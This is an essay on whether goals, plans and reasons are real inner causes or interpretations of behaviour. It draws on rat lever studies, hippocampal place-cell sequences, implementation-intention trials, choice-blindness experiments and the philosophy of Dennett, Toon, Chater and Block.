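From these findings, goals seem to influence adults more than the research on rats would suggest, though a few days of pressing keys is little practice compared with years of walking to the same shops. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* raises the possibility that measurable habits take weeks or months to form. Its participants did say that their responses felt more automatic with practice, and those who felt this more strongly also made more slips.

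Observers tend to see plans where there may be none. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which someone repeatedly took the same route home, and then opened a shortcut. After watching two trips, 94 per cent predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86 per cent still predicted it. In studies of virtual mazes, however, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that opened up later. A neighbour who sees the woman walk towards the post office every morning is therefore likely to overestimate how much she plans.

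### Routes that the brain runs through in advance

Devaluation shows that something in the rat matters but doesn't identify it. Brain recordings can provide some of the missing detail. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one particular spot. Researchers can work out where a rat is just by recording many of these cells at once. While a rat is standing still, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if it were running along a path. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* reports that these sequences last about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

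Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded place-cell sequences in four rats in an open arena, two metres square, with 36 food wells. The rats alternated between looking for food in an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well that stayed the same all day. Before a rat set off for home, the sequences tended to run from its current position to the home well, and they predicted the route it then took. This happened even when the rat had never made that trip before, so the sequence could not have been a replay of it.

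*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (August 2026) reports a later experiment on the destination itself. In most earlier tasks, the goal stayed the same or each goal had its own route, which makes it hard to tell activity about a goal from activity about a path. In the three seconds before the animals left their starting wells, while they were still stationary, the sequences differed according to where the animals were about to go.

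There are signs of something similar in people. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, participants worked through sequences of animals. Some sequences had a shared ending but different beginnings, and others the reverse. In certain comparisons, hippocampal activity was more similar between sequences with a shared ending than between those with a shared beginning. The opposite would be expected if the hippocampus tracked only current or past steps.

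These findings show that a state is present before the act, more convincingly than anything in the research on levers. But they do not show that the animal uses the sequence to choose its route. *Skipping ahead*, a review of this research, notes that place cells also represent where an animal has just been, so their activity need not be a plan for where to go next. The hippocampus could also be registering a decision made elsewhere in the rat's brain.

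Errors offer one way to check. If the sequences guide the animal, they ought to go wrong when it does. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* followed rats that had to return to a location where they had just found a reward. As the rats gained experience, the sequences extended further ahead of them, but this happened on correct trials and error trials alike. (The sequences did differ between the two in other ways, so the result is mixed.)

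Silencing the hippocampus is a more informative test. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* did this with a drug in rats that were doing a task like Pfeiffer and Foster's, and the rats could still run new routes to the goal. The dose was strong enough to badly impair them on a different memory task. So hippocampal sequences are apparently not necessary for finding the way to a familiar goal in this kind of arena, though they may still help when the hippocampus is working, or be indispensable for harder problems. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* uses a computer model to show how they could be useful in principle. A memory of the goal and a map of the surroundings are enough for the model to generate sequences along routes that the simulated animal has never taken, and following them leads it to the goal.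 But at present the evidence that a rat consults a route in advance is weaker than the evidence that it knows what a lever is for.

### Later words and later moves

The psychologist Karl Lashley found evidence of preparation in people without recording from any cells. In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), he argued against the theory that a sequence of movements is a chain in which the sensation of each movement triggers the next. A skilled pianist's fingers move too fast for that, because a signal cannot travel from the finger to the brain and back before the next note. The theory also has trouble explaining how the same sounds can occur in different orders in different words. If each sound triggered the next, a speaker could not know which word she was in the middle of.

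Slips of the tongue support Lashley's argument. Someone who means to say "our dear old queen" may say "our queer old dean" instead. The beginning of "queen" comes out two words early, which is good evidence that the speaker had already begun to prepare the word and that this affected what came out. The slip is poor evidence of a plan for the whole speech, because sounds usually change places between words that are close together. Researchers now look for the same kind of anticipation in language models, which also produce text one piece at a time.

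Games make it easier to study how far ahead people look when they deliberately plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game is simple enough that researchers can estimate how far ahead someone is thinking, which is hard in chess, but complex enough that players need to think ahead. The researchers built a model of a player who scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations, and sometimes overlooks things before picking a move. They fitted the model to individual players' choices to estimate how many moves ahead each one searched. Stronger players searched further ahead, both in the laboratory and among many people playing on their phones.

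The depth is an inference from the model, so a defender of the interpretation view could say that the players merely behave as if they searched. The model also predicted how long players took to move and where they looked on the board, which is harder to explain if it describes only their choices. Even so, the search it describes isn't much like following a plan, because a player who has thought several moves ahead makes only one of them, and then has to think again when the opponent does something unexpected.

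### Changing what people intend

Most plans that people talk about in everyday life are made well before the action, as when someone decides on Monday to go for a run on Thursday. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, divide the course of an action into four phases: weighing up wishes, planning how to achieve the chosen one, acting, and evaluating the result. They call the step from the first phase to the second crossing the Rubicon, after the river that Caesar crossed to start a civil war. Before this step people ask whether the outcome is desirable and feasible, and after it they ask how to bring it about.

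People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but this is weak evidence that the intention makes a difference, since fit people may find both the intending and the exercise easier. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore included only experiments, 47 in all, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and later measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average person in a treatment group ended up with a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

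Behaviour did change, which would be surprising if intentions were only stories people tell afterwards. But it changed only about half as much as the intentions did, a shortfall psychologists call the intention-behaviour gap. The experiments also isolate a single inner state less well than the devaluation studies do. A leaflet that strengthens someone's intention to exercise might also teach her something about exercise or make her more confident, and either of these could get her to exercise.

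Studies of people's intentions have an advantage over research on rats because the researchers could ask people what they intended. Treatments that change what people say they will do also change what they do, which would be odd if their statements had no connection with what moved them. Whether people consciously decide before their brains start preparing a movement is a separate question. Achtziger and Gollwitzer add that a person may be unaware of the goal guiding her action while she acts, so she may not be thinking about an intention even when it is affecting her behaviour.

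Adding a plan can narrow the gap. An implementation intention specifies when, where and how a person will act, typically in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Someone who intends to write to her sister might decide, "If I have finished supper, I will sit down at the desk and write." The usual explanation is that she will then notice the moment when it comes and act without deciding again. If that is right, the plan works rather like a habit, in that a cue sets off the action, but she formed it in one sitting and to serve a goal.

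*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) combined 642 tests of such plans and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. These averages are probably too high, because successful experiments are easier to publish than failures. *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman and colleagues, 2011) reports a smaller effect in a field trial. Employees of a large company received reminders about free flu vaccinations at work. Among those who got an ordinary reminder, 33 per cent had the vaccination. The rate was about four percentage points higher among those whose reminder also had a space for writing down a date and time. The trial isolates the effect of planning quite well, because both groups received the same information and differed only in this prompt.

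A plan that specifies only a date and a time still leaves open which corridor to take to the clinic and what to do if there is a queue. Most of the states found in these experiments are similarly incomplete. A rat can know what a lever brings without having worked out how to move its paws, and a speaker can have the next few words ready without knowing how the sentence will end. Such states are enough to refute the claim that goals and plans are always made up afterwards. But none of the experiments required a complete set of steps, and they give no reason to think that one lies behind an ordinary walk to the shops.

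## How often do people invent the reasons for what they did?

An intention can affect what people do without their knowing it. The woman who went out to post a letter sincerely told her neighbour that she had gone out for bread. To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers have to know the cause of an action better than the person who acted, and in ordinary life they rarely do. Psychologists have therefore set up situations in which they control the cause, or secretly replace what a person chose with something else. These situations are unusual, so the resulting percentages don't measure how often people invent reasons in everyday life.

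### Identical stockings

In the most famous experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's article, interviewers posing as market researchers asked shoppers to compare four pairs of nylon stockings, without telling them that all four were the same. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular account of the study. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

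This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their behaviour using general theories of cause and effect, since few people think that stockings are nicer because of their place in a row. On this view, people's reports should be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause, as when someone says she shut the window because of the noise.

The article also draws on research on changes of opinion. People who write an essay against their own view, and feel that they could have refused, typically move towards the view in the essay. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked people who had just written such an essay what they had thought a week earlier. They said they had held their new opinion all along, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

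The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that it influenced any particular shopper, since some would have picked the same pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, call the task strange and contrived, because real customers choose between products that differ. When the options are identical, any reason that mentions the quality of the chosen pair has to be wrong.

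*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have tested the wrong thing. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, and that the position of the stockings is a cause of that process, not a part of it. Suppose a shopper felt each pair in turn, thought the last one was the silkiest and took it. She could describe all of this correctly without knowing that the pair felt silky because it came last. This defence is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because people who ask "why?" often want to know about such causes.

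### A reason for the shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose severe epilepsy had been treated by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture on a patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

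The parts of his brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga suggested that an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere makes sense of whatever the person does, and NEJM Clinician connects this idea with later research on healthy people. The case shows that someone can explain his action fluently and sincerely without access to its cause. But this patient lacked access because of an operation, so we can't infer from his answer what people with intact brains have access to.

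### Swapped photographs

In choice blindness experiments, healthy people sometimes give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

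Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something brought the total to at most 26 per cent. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time, participants caught no more than 27 per cent of swaps on the spot. If anything, these rates overstate how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because anyone who has caught one starts to look out for the next.

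Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those that did just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman was then shown the other woman and said he liked her dark hair. A few participants instead praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, presumably giving a reason for their original choice.

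Later experiments found choice blindness for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Owen McLaughlin and Jason Somerville extended the research to decisions about money in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (2013).

In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices in much more detail. They collected explanations from 80 new participants and analysed 228 for real choices and 163 for undetected swaps. They expected huge differences but found almost none in hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, word length, tense or the linguistic signs of lying. When people had talked for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. But with over thirty measures, a few differences will appear by chance, and neither of these remained significant after correcting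 for that. Using the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

In a commentary on the study, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggest that people may use the same process to justify real choices as to justify swapped ones. If so, people would normally invent their reasons, and an accurate explanation would be right only by chance. The similar wording of explanations for real and swapped choices is poor evidence for this, because anyone who explains why a face is attractive will talk about eyes, hair and smiles, whether from memory or from the photograph in front of them. Lies and truthful statements are also worded alike, and that does not mean they come from the same source. Johansson and colleagues mention that the best software for telling them apart by wording alone is right only about 60 to 65 per cent of the time.

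A later experiment gives some support to the idea that people work out what they chose partly from what they did. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action.

### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

A participant may notice a swap and say nothing. The experimenters didn't ask people to report anything odd, and it is awkward to tell a researcher that he has given you the wrong card. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested how often people notice without saying so. The participants made their choices on a computer while a camera recorded the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the experimenters told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs again and asked which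 ones had been affected.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer made a swap in eight of each person's thirty trials. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps when they happened. Afterwards, they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, or 83 per cent, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. Only 10 of the 41 reported the first swap when it happened, which is close to the low rates in earlier studies, but 31 identified it later.

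Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had come up with reasons for the picture on the screen. People who mentioned only some of the swaps more often thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. If their later accounts are right, the people who knowingly explained the wrong picture were going along with what they took to be the task. They were not confabulating, since confabulation has to be sincere.

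The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like the original study, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps immediately, but later identified only 20 of the 68 that they had not reported. They may never have noticed the rest, or they may have noticed them and then forgotten. Forgetting probably accounts for some of the failures, because participants also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps that they *had* reported.

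In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, including when they said nothing. This is good evidence that the original choice had left some trace, but weaker evidence that people were aware of the mismatch. In the second experiment, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. An earlier eye-tracking study also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, which its researchers thought might reflect mental effort in people unaware of the swap. The memory test is better evidence of awareness, but people who have just learned about the swaps can look at a pair, see which picture they prefer, and infer that the computer showed them the other.

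*Restoring sight in choice blindness* calls its evidence for unreported noticing conclusive, which is too strong for the faces. For the colour photographs, it is hard to believe that most of the participants who said nothing had failed to notice the swap. It is uncertain how far this applies to the card trick. A participant at a computer can blame a wrong picture on a technical fault, but someone who has just watched a man slide a photograph across a table has good reason to think it is the one she pointed to.

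Some participants may also have changed their minds. Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett suggest in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (2021) that a participant who explains why she chose the swapped photograph may be right about which face she now prefers, and unaware only that her preference has changed. This would fit Bem and McConnell's finding that people remember their old opinions as matching their new ones. In the pupil experiments, some participants said that the choice was a toss-up, or found something to like in the other picture. But many of them later identified the swap, so at least some were aware that something had changed.

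### People who know how they chose

Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether introspection contributes anything by describing the situation to outside observers and asking them to predict what had influenced the participants. If the observers did as well as the participants, there would be no reason to think the participants had special knowledge. Such studies petered out in the 1980s without a clear result. One problem, later researchers pointed out, was that many of the studies were based on the assumption that everyone weighs all the features of every option, when people often take shortcuts.

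*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that address this problem, with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, each participant made a hundred choices, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. The experimenters varied these attributes from one choice to the next so they could estimate how much each one affected the decision.

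The standard model gives each option a value by adding up its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ might be the size of a home on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ how much the person cares about size. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else 0. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.1) then gets a value of 0.695, and a small home with a good kitchen (0.3 and 0.9) gets 0.405, so she chooses the large one. Someone who looked only at size would make the same choice, so it takes many choices to tell these two people apart.

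The models allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. People can combine these shortcuts, and only about 40 per cent of participants used none of them. After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said whether they had used them. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later.

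In the two remaining studies, observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to work out how that person had decided. The observers were paid more the more accurate they were, but the original participants were not rewarded for accuracy. In the table of results, a correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights followed the fitted ones perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

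| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who described their use of all three shortcuts correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

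People knew what had mattered to them better than paid observers who had seen every choice they made. They described their method much less accurately, but still did better than chance and the observers. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Their average prediction for the shortcuts, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

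These results meet the first section's standard for evidence of introspection, because the participants' accounts matched an independent test better than those of well-informed observers did. They also count against part of Nisbett and Wilson's theory. The theory can explain why people reported accurately on things as noticeable and relevant as size and price, but it also implies that observers with the same general knowledge should have been equally accurate.

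Introspection is still only one possible explanation. A participant might know from past experience that she can't stand small homes, and work out from that what she must have done. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which makes this less likely. The fitted weights also summarise what a person chose, so they don't show that she has nine separate weights inside her head. A defender of the interpretation view could say that the participants knew the pattern of their own choices unusually well.

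Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Some participants were almost perfect and others did worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves did not predict who would be accurate. The setting also favoured accuracy, because people buying real homes don't get a table of everything that might influence their choice.

### When an urge begins

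Some people doubt reports about actions because of a different experiment, which concerned timing rather than reasons. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot move quickly round a clock face. Participants then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about a fifth of a second before the movement. But electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about half a second before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain had made the decision before the person was aware of it.

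In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity fluctuates at random, and in their model a person who has agreed to move at some point does so when these fluctuations cross a threshold. Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Since the movement occurs only when activity has drifted high enough, the average will show a slow rise even if nothing was decided when the rise began. The decision might then come when activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the reported urge. The model fits the recordings well, but it doesn't prove that the times people report are accurate.

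Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about intentions formed well in advance. Minutes before the signal or the urge, Libet's participants had already agreed to move a finger. They only had to pick a moment, and they had no reason to prefer one to another. Someone who decides on Monday to go for a run on Thursday has a reason for running and often a reason for choosing that day. Even if an unconscious process starts her first step, her decision on Monday may have caused her to put on her running shoes.

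### Justifying a choice and naming its cause

Bortolotti distinguishes between justifying a choice and reporting what caused it. "Why did you choose her?" can be a request for either. A participant who looks at the photograph in her hand and says "she has lovely eyes" may be giving a good reason to prefer that face, and may not mean to describe what went on in her head a few seconds earlier. Morris and colleagues made this misunderstanding less likely by asking people how much they had cared about size, traffic and the kitchen when they chose.

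Even with this distinction, some answers are mistaken. "I chose her because of her dark hair" is a claim about the past, and it is false if the speaker chose the blonde. The patient's answer about the chicken shed was also mistaken, because the shed justified having a shovel but had nothing to do with why the patient's left hand pointed to one. The distinction still helps to explain why people answer so readily, since they can usually find something good about what they seem to have chosen, whether or not they can remember choosing it.

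The strength of a preference also matters. In both pupil experiments, people who were more confident in a choice were more likely to speak up when the computer swapped it. In the experiment with faces, they also spoke up more often when the two faces differed more in attractiveness. Johansson and colleagues had found no effect of how alike the faces looked, but two faces can look different and be equally attractive. A chance to win a voucher made no detectable difference. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of swaps in an earlier study, and that adults answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught nearly all of them. People seem most likely to notice swaps involving things they know well or already have views on.

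Trust in the experimenter has the opposite effect. A participant who insists on their memory has to accuse him of a trick or doubt their own eyes, and few people would think that worth the trouble over a photograph of a stranger. Giving way can even be reasonable, since people misremember small choices far more often than researchers secretly swap photographs. But a neighbour who asks the woman about her walk has no hidden photograph, and usually no way of knowing whether her answer is right.

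None of these failures shows that the person had no goal. The shoppers wanted to pick out the best pair of stockings but were unaware of one influence on how they chose. The split-brain patient's left hand pointed to the shovel because a shovel goes with snow, and Gazzaniga and LeDoux had asked him to point to a matching picture. In the choice blindness experiments, participants chose a face before anyone swapped the photographs, and their pupil responses suggest that some trace of that choice remained even while they praised the other face.

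The psychologist Nick Chater goes further and concludes from findings like these that people have no hidden beliefs or motives to get wrong. That conclusion needs an additional argument about what beliefs and motives are, because the findings are about what people say. A false explanation may affect what someone does next, but it can't change why she acted.

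## Are goals and plans only a way of describing behaviour?

On the interpretation view, people can have goals without having beliefs and motives as separate items in the head. If beliefs and motives had to be such items, Chater might be right that people have none. The best-known argument for the interpretation view, in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), starts from how people predict one another.

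### Predicting what she will do

Dennett calls the method the intentional stance. Philosophers use "intentional" to mean being about something, as beliefs and desires are. To take this stance, we treat a person as a rational agent and work out what she ought to believe, given her situation and experience, and what she ought to want. Then we predict that she will act on those beliefs to get what she wants.

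A neighbour who sees the woman set out with her letter can predict what she will do without knowing anything about her brain. He can assume that she wants the letter to arrive and that she knows where the post office is, since she has lived nearby for years, so he predicts that she will turn towards it. If he knows that the post office is shut today and that she has had no chance to find out, he predicts that she will walk there anyway and try the door.

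In using the method, we assume by default that people have true beliefs about the things that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn about. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the person had reason to trust. Desires for food, comfort or freedom from pain need no explanation, and many other desires are for ways to get these things. We start by assuming that people are perfectly rational and lower our expectations as the evidence requires.

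Dennett calls it the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that this would work on anything. We could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it won't move. He replies that we already knew it wouldn't, and chose the belief and the desire to fit. The stance often lets us make predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we have no other practical way of making.

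Dennett argues that the patterns the intentional stance picks out are there whether or not anyone makes use of them, so having a goal does not depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the physics of their particles, and so do not need the stance. Dennett answers that they could still miss these patterns. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, without seeing that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and the market would have reacted in the same way.

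### Patterns without a matching part

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. But if each row consists of ten black dots, ten white dots, ten black dots and so on, we can send that rule instead. If printing errors have changed nine of the dots, we can send the rule with 90 bits of corrections, since ten bits are enough to say where each error is. With too many errors, the corrections take up all the bits that the rule saves.

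"She is out to post the letter" is a short description in this sense, and it can allow for a few exceptions, such as her stopping to stroke a cat.

Dennett then produces much the same picture in two ways. In the first, a program prints sharp black bars and then adds errors. In the second, it scatters dots thickly around five centres and thinly in between, with no edges. It then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots and gives them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appear, although no instruction specified their edges.

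The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are stored in the brain as formulae in a language of thought, and that behaviour is a noisy sign of them. Dennett doubts this. He thinks natural selection and learning can make a creature behave sensibly without storing the rules for doing so, just as a bird's wing works by the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He argues that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim to have proved it wrong.

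Language can also make desires look more exact than they were. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is surprised when the waiter asks how many. He thinks people often face similar demands in ordinary conversation and so commit themselves to something more specific than they wanted before they spoke. If someone asked the woman exactly what she wanted from her walk, her answer might draw a distinction she had not made before.

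What is inside a system still matters. A simple thermostat could just as well control the level of water in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagines giving it eyes that notice shivering, ears that hear complaints and the job of buying fuel. With these additions, it would need a much more complex inner organisation and could do fewer and fewer other jobs. Versatile behaviour is therefore evidence of complexity inside, but not evidence that each goal has its own part.

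### A notebook in the head

Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, accepts these patterns in behaviour but holds that people describe them using a fiction. When we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden, we pretend that he is carrying something to make a true statement about his finances and his sleepless nights. When we say that Tom believes his train leaves at 12.03, we treat him as if he had a notebook in his head with the time written in it. There is no notebook, but the statement is true if Tom hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" when someone asks.

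Critics object that treating something as a fiction takes imagination, which is a mental state, so fictionalists rely on what they call fictional. Toon replies that pretending is a public activity with rules, like telling a story, and need not involve imagining anything. For example, an actor at the end of a long tour can go on pretending to be a police inspector while thinking about his weekend plans. This reply avoids the contradiction, but Toon accepts that someone still has to explain how public language and pretence work.

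Fictionalism differs here from Dennett's view. Toon holds that written and spoken sentences literally have meaning, which they get from social norms, and that people borrow this idea to talk about minds. Dennett draws no sharp line between literal and metaphorical cases, and places everything from thermostats to Sherlock Holmes on one scale.

Toon also argues that the everyday idea of an inner representation is incoherent, because maps and sentences represent things by convention and there are no conventions inside the head. This argument works against a literal notebook in the head, but it is less convincing against an inner state that merely stands for something, since such a state need not depend on a convention. Place cells that fire in order along a route a rat has yet to run are a possible example, although the evidence that rats consult them is weak. Toon accepts that there could be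 a technical notion of this kind, but doubts that such states would be what people ordinarily mean by beliefs and desires.

### Nothing beneath the surface?

Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no store of beliefs and motives for introspection to find. In his view, the brain improvises thoughts as it needs them, drawing on memories of earlier ones. Because their answers come fluently, people wrongly conclude that the answers were there all along. He compares real people with characters in novels, who have no hidden motives for a reader to discover.

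The three views differ about the woman as she ties her shoes at home, thinking about nothing in particular. Dennett would say she already has the goal of posting the letter, if that is the best way to predict what she does next. Toon could agree, but would add that any picture of a note in her head is make-believe. Chater would say she has no such motive stored away, though she will come up with one if somebody asks where she is going.

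Chater relies partly on experiments in which people explain choices they never made. These are good evidence against the idea that people simply read their motives from an inner record. But people can misdescribe motives they do have, so false reports alone don't show that people have no motives. To show that, Chater needs evidence that people's behaviour lacks any stable direction.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. These people probably didn't have an exact price in mind beforehand, but they could still have already liked chocolate.

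Other evidence counts against the conclusion that goals and plans are only a way of describing behaviour. Rats pressed a lever less for a food they had learned to dislike, people chose fairly consistently between homes, and treatments that strengthened intentions also changed behaviour.

Chater can say that memories of past thoughts and choices keep people consistent. But if they do, something lasts from breakfast until the woman reaches the post office and keeps her heading there, and Dennett would count that as having a goal. Chater's account is convincing for exact prices and for hasty reasons about a stranger's face, but much less so for a wish that organises a whole morning.

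### A machine that looks up its answers

A different objection to the interpretation view is that behaviour can look purposeful for the wrong reasons. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines programmers who write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and continues in the same way.

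Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though its replies might make it seem to be trying to cheer someone up or change the subject. If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only copies each one's moves against the other.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. On a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour of conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to be right about possible cases as well as practical ones. He also doesn't see the one-hour limit as a weakness, since people can't talk for ever.

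Block argues against a behaviourist definition of intelligence, but his argument extends easily to goals. Dennett can reply that in practice anything so versatile would need a complex inner organisation. This is a good reason to trust the stance in everyday life, but it doesn't show that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. A supporter might say instead that the replies do reveal the programmers' goals. That seems right, but we have to know how the machine works to know whose goals they are.

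The example doesn't show that each goal is a separate inner item. Block would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. He rules out some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up replies that somebody else thought of, but allows many others.

### Can a pattern make anything happen?

If the woman's goal is a pattern in her behaviour, and her walk is part of that pattern, it seems odd to say that the goal made her walk. In the same way, a row of black bars in a picture doesn't cause its third bar to be there.

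Dennett thinks this objection uses too narrow an idea of causation. He asks us to compare a sign reading "Free Lunch" in the window of a New York restaurant with the same sign in Tokyo. The size of the crowd depends much more on what the sign means to passers-by than on its colour or lettering. We can test this by varying the meaning and the lettering separately. For Dennett, finding a pattern that supports such predictions is already finding a cause.

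This brings back the disagreement between Curry and Davidson. The size of the crowd depends on beliefs about lunch, but to show that these beliefs helped to produce it, we need to know what happens in each person between reading the sign and opening the door. Dennett can agree that something happens there. The woman's case is similar, because writing a letter yesterday can't move her legs today unless it left some trace in her. But that trace could be spread widely through her brain, with no part that just means "post the letter". So the objection gives us good reason to expect inner causes, though not to expect a separate one for each goal we name.

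### Two goals for the same step

Behaviour may also fit more than one set of goals. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to Ella and bet on what she will do. Both win often enough to make money. Brown predicts that she will take her own life and Jones does not. If Brown is right, Jones can still treat this as one of the errors he allows for, as Brown does with his own wrong predictions. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. But he thinks some interpretations are wrong, because their defenders have to invent ever stranger stories to save them.

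*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) suggests that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, which some people will find hard to accept about something so serious. It also suggests that it is unfair to discard these concepts because they don't give an exact answer in every conceivable situation.

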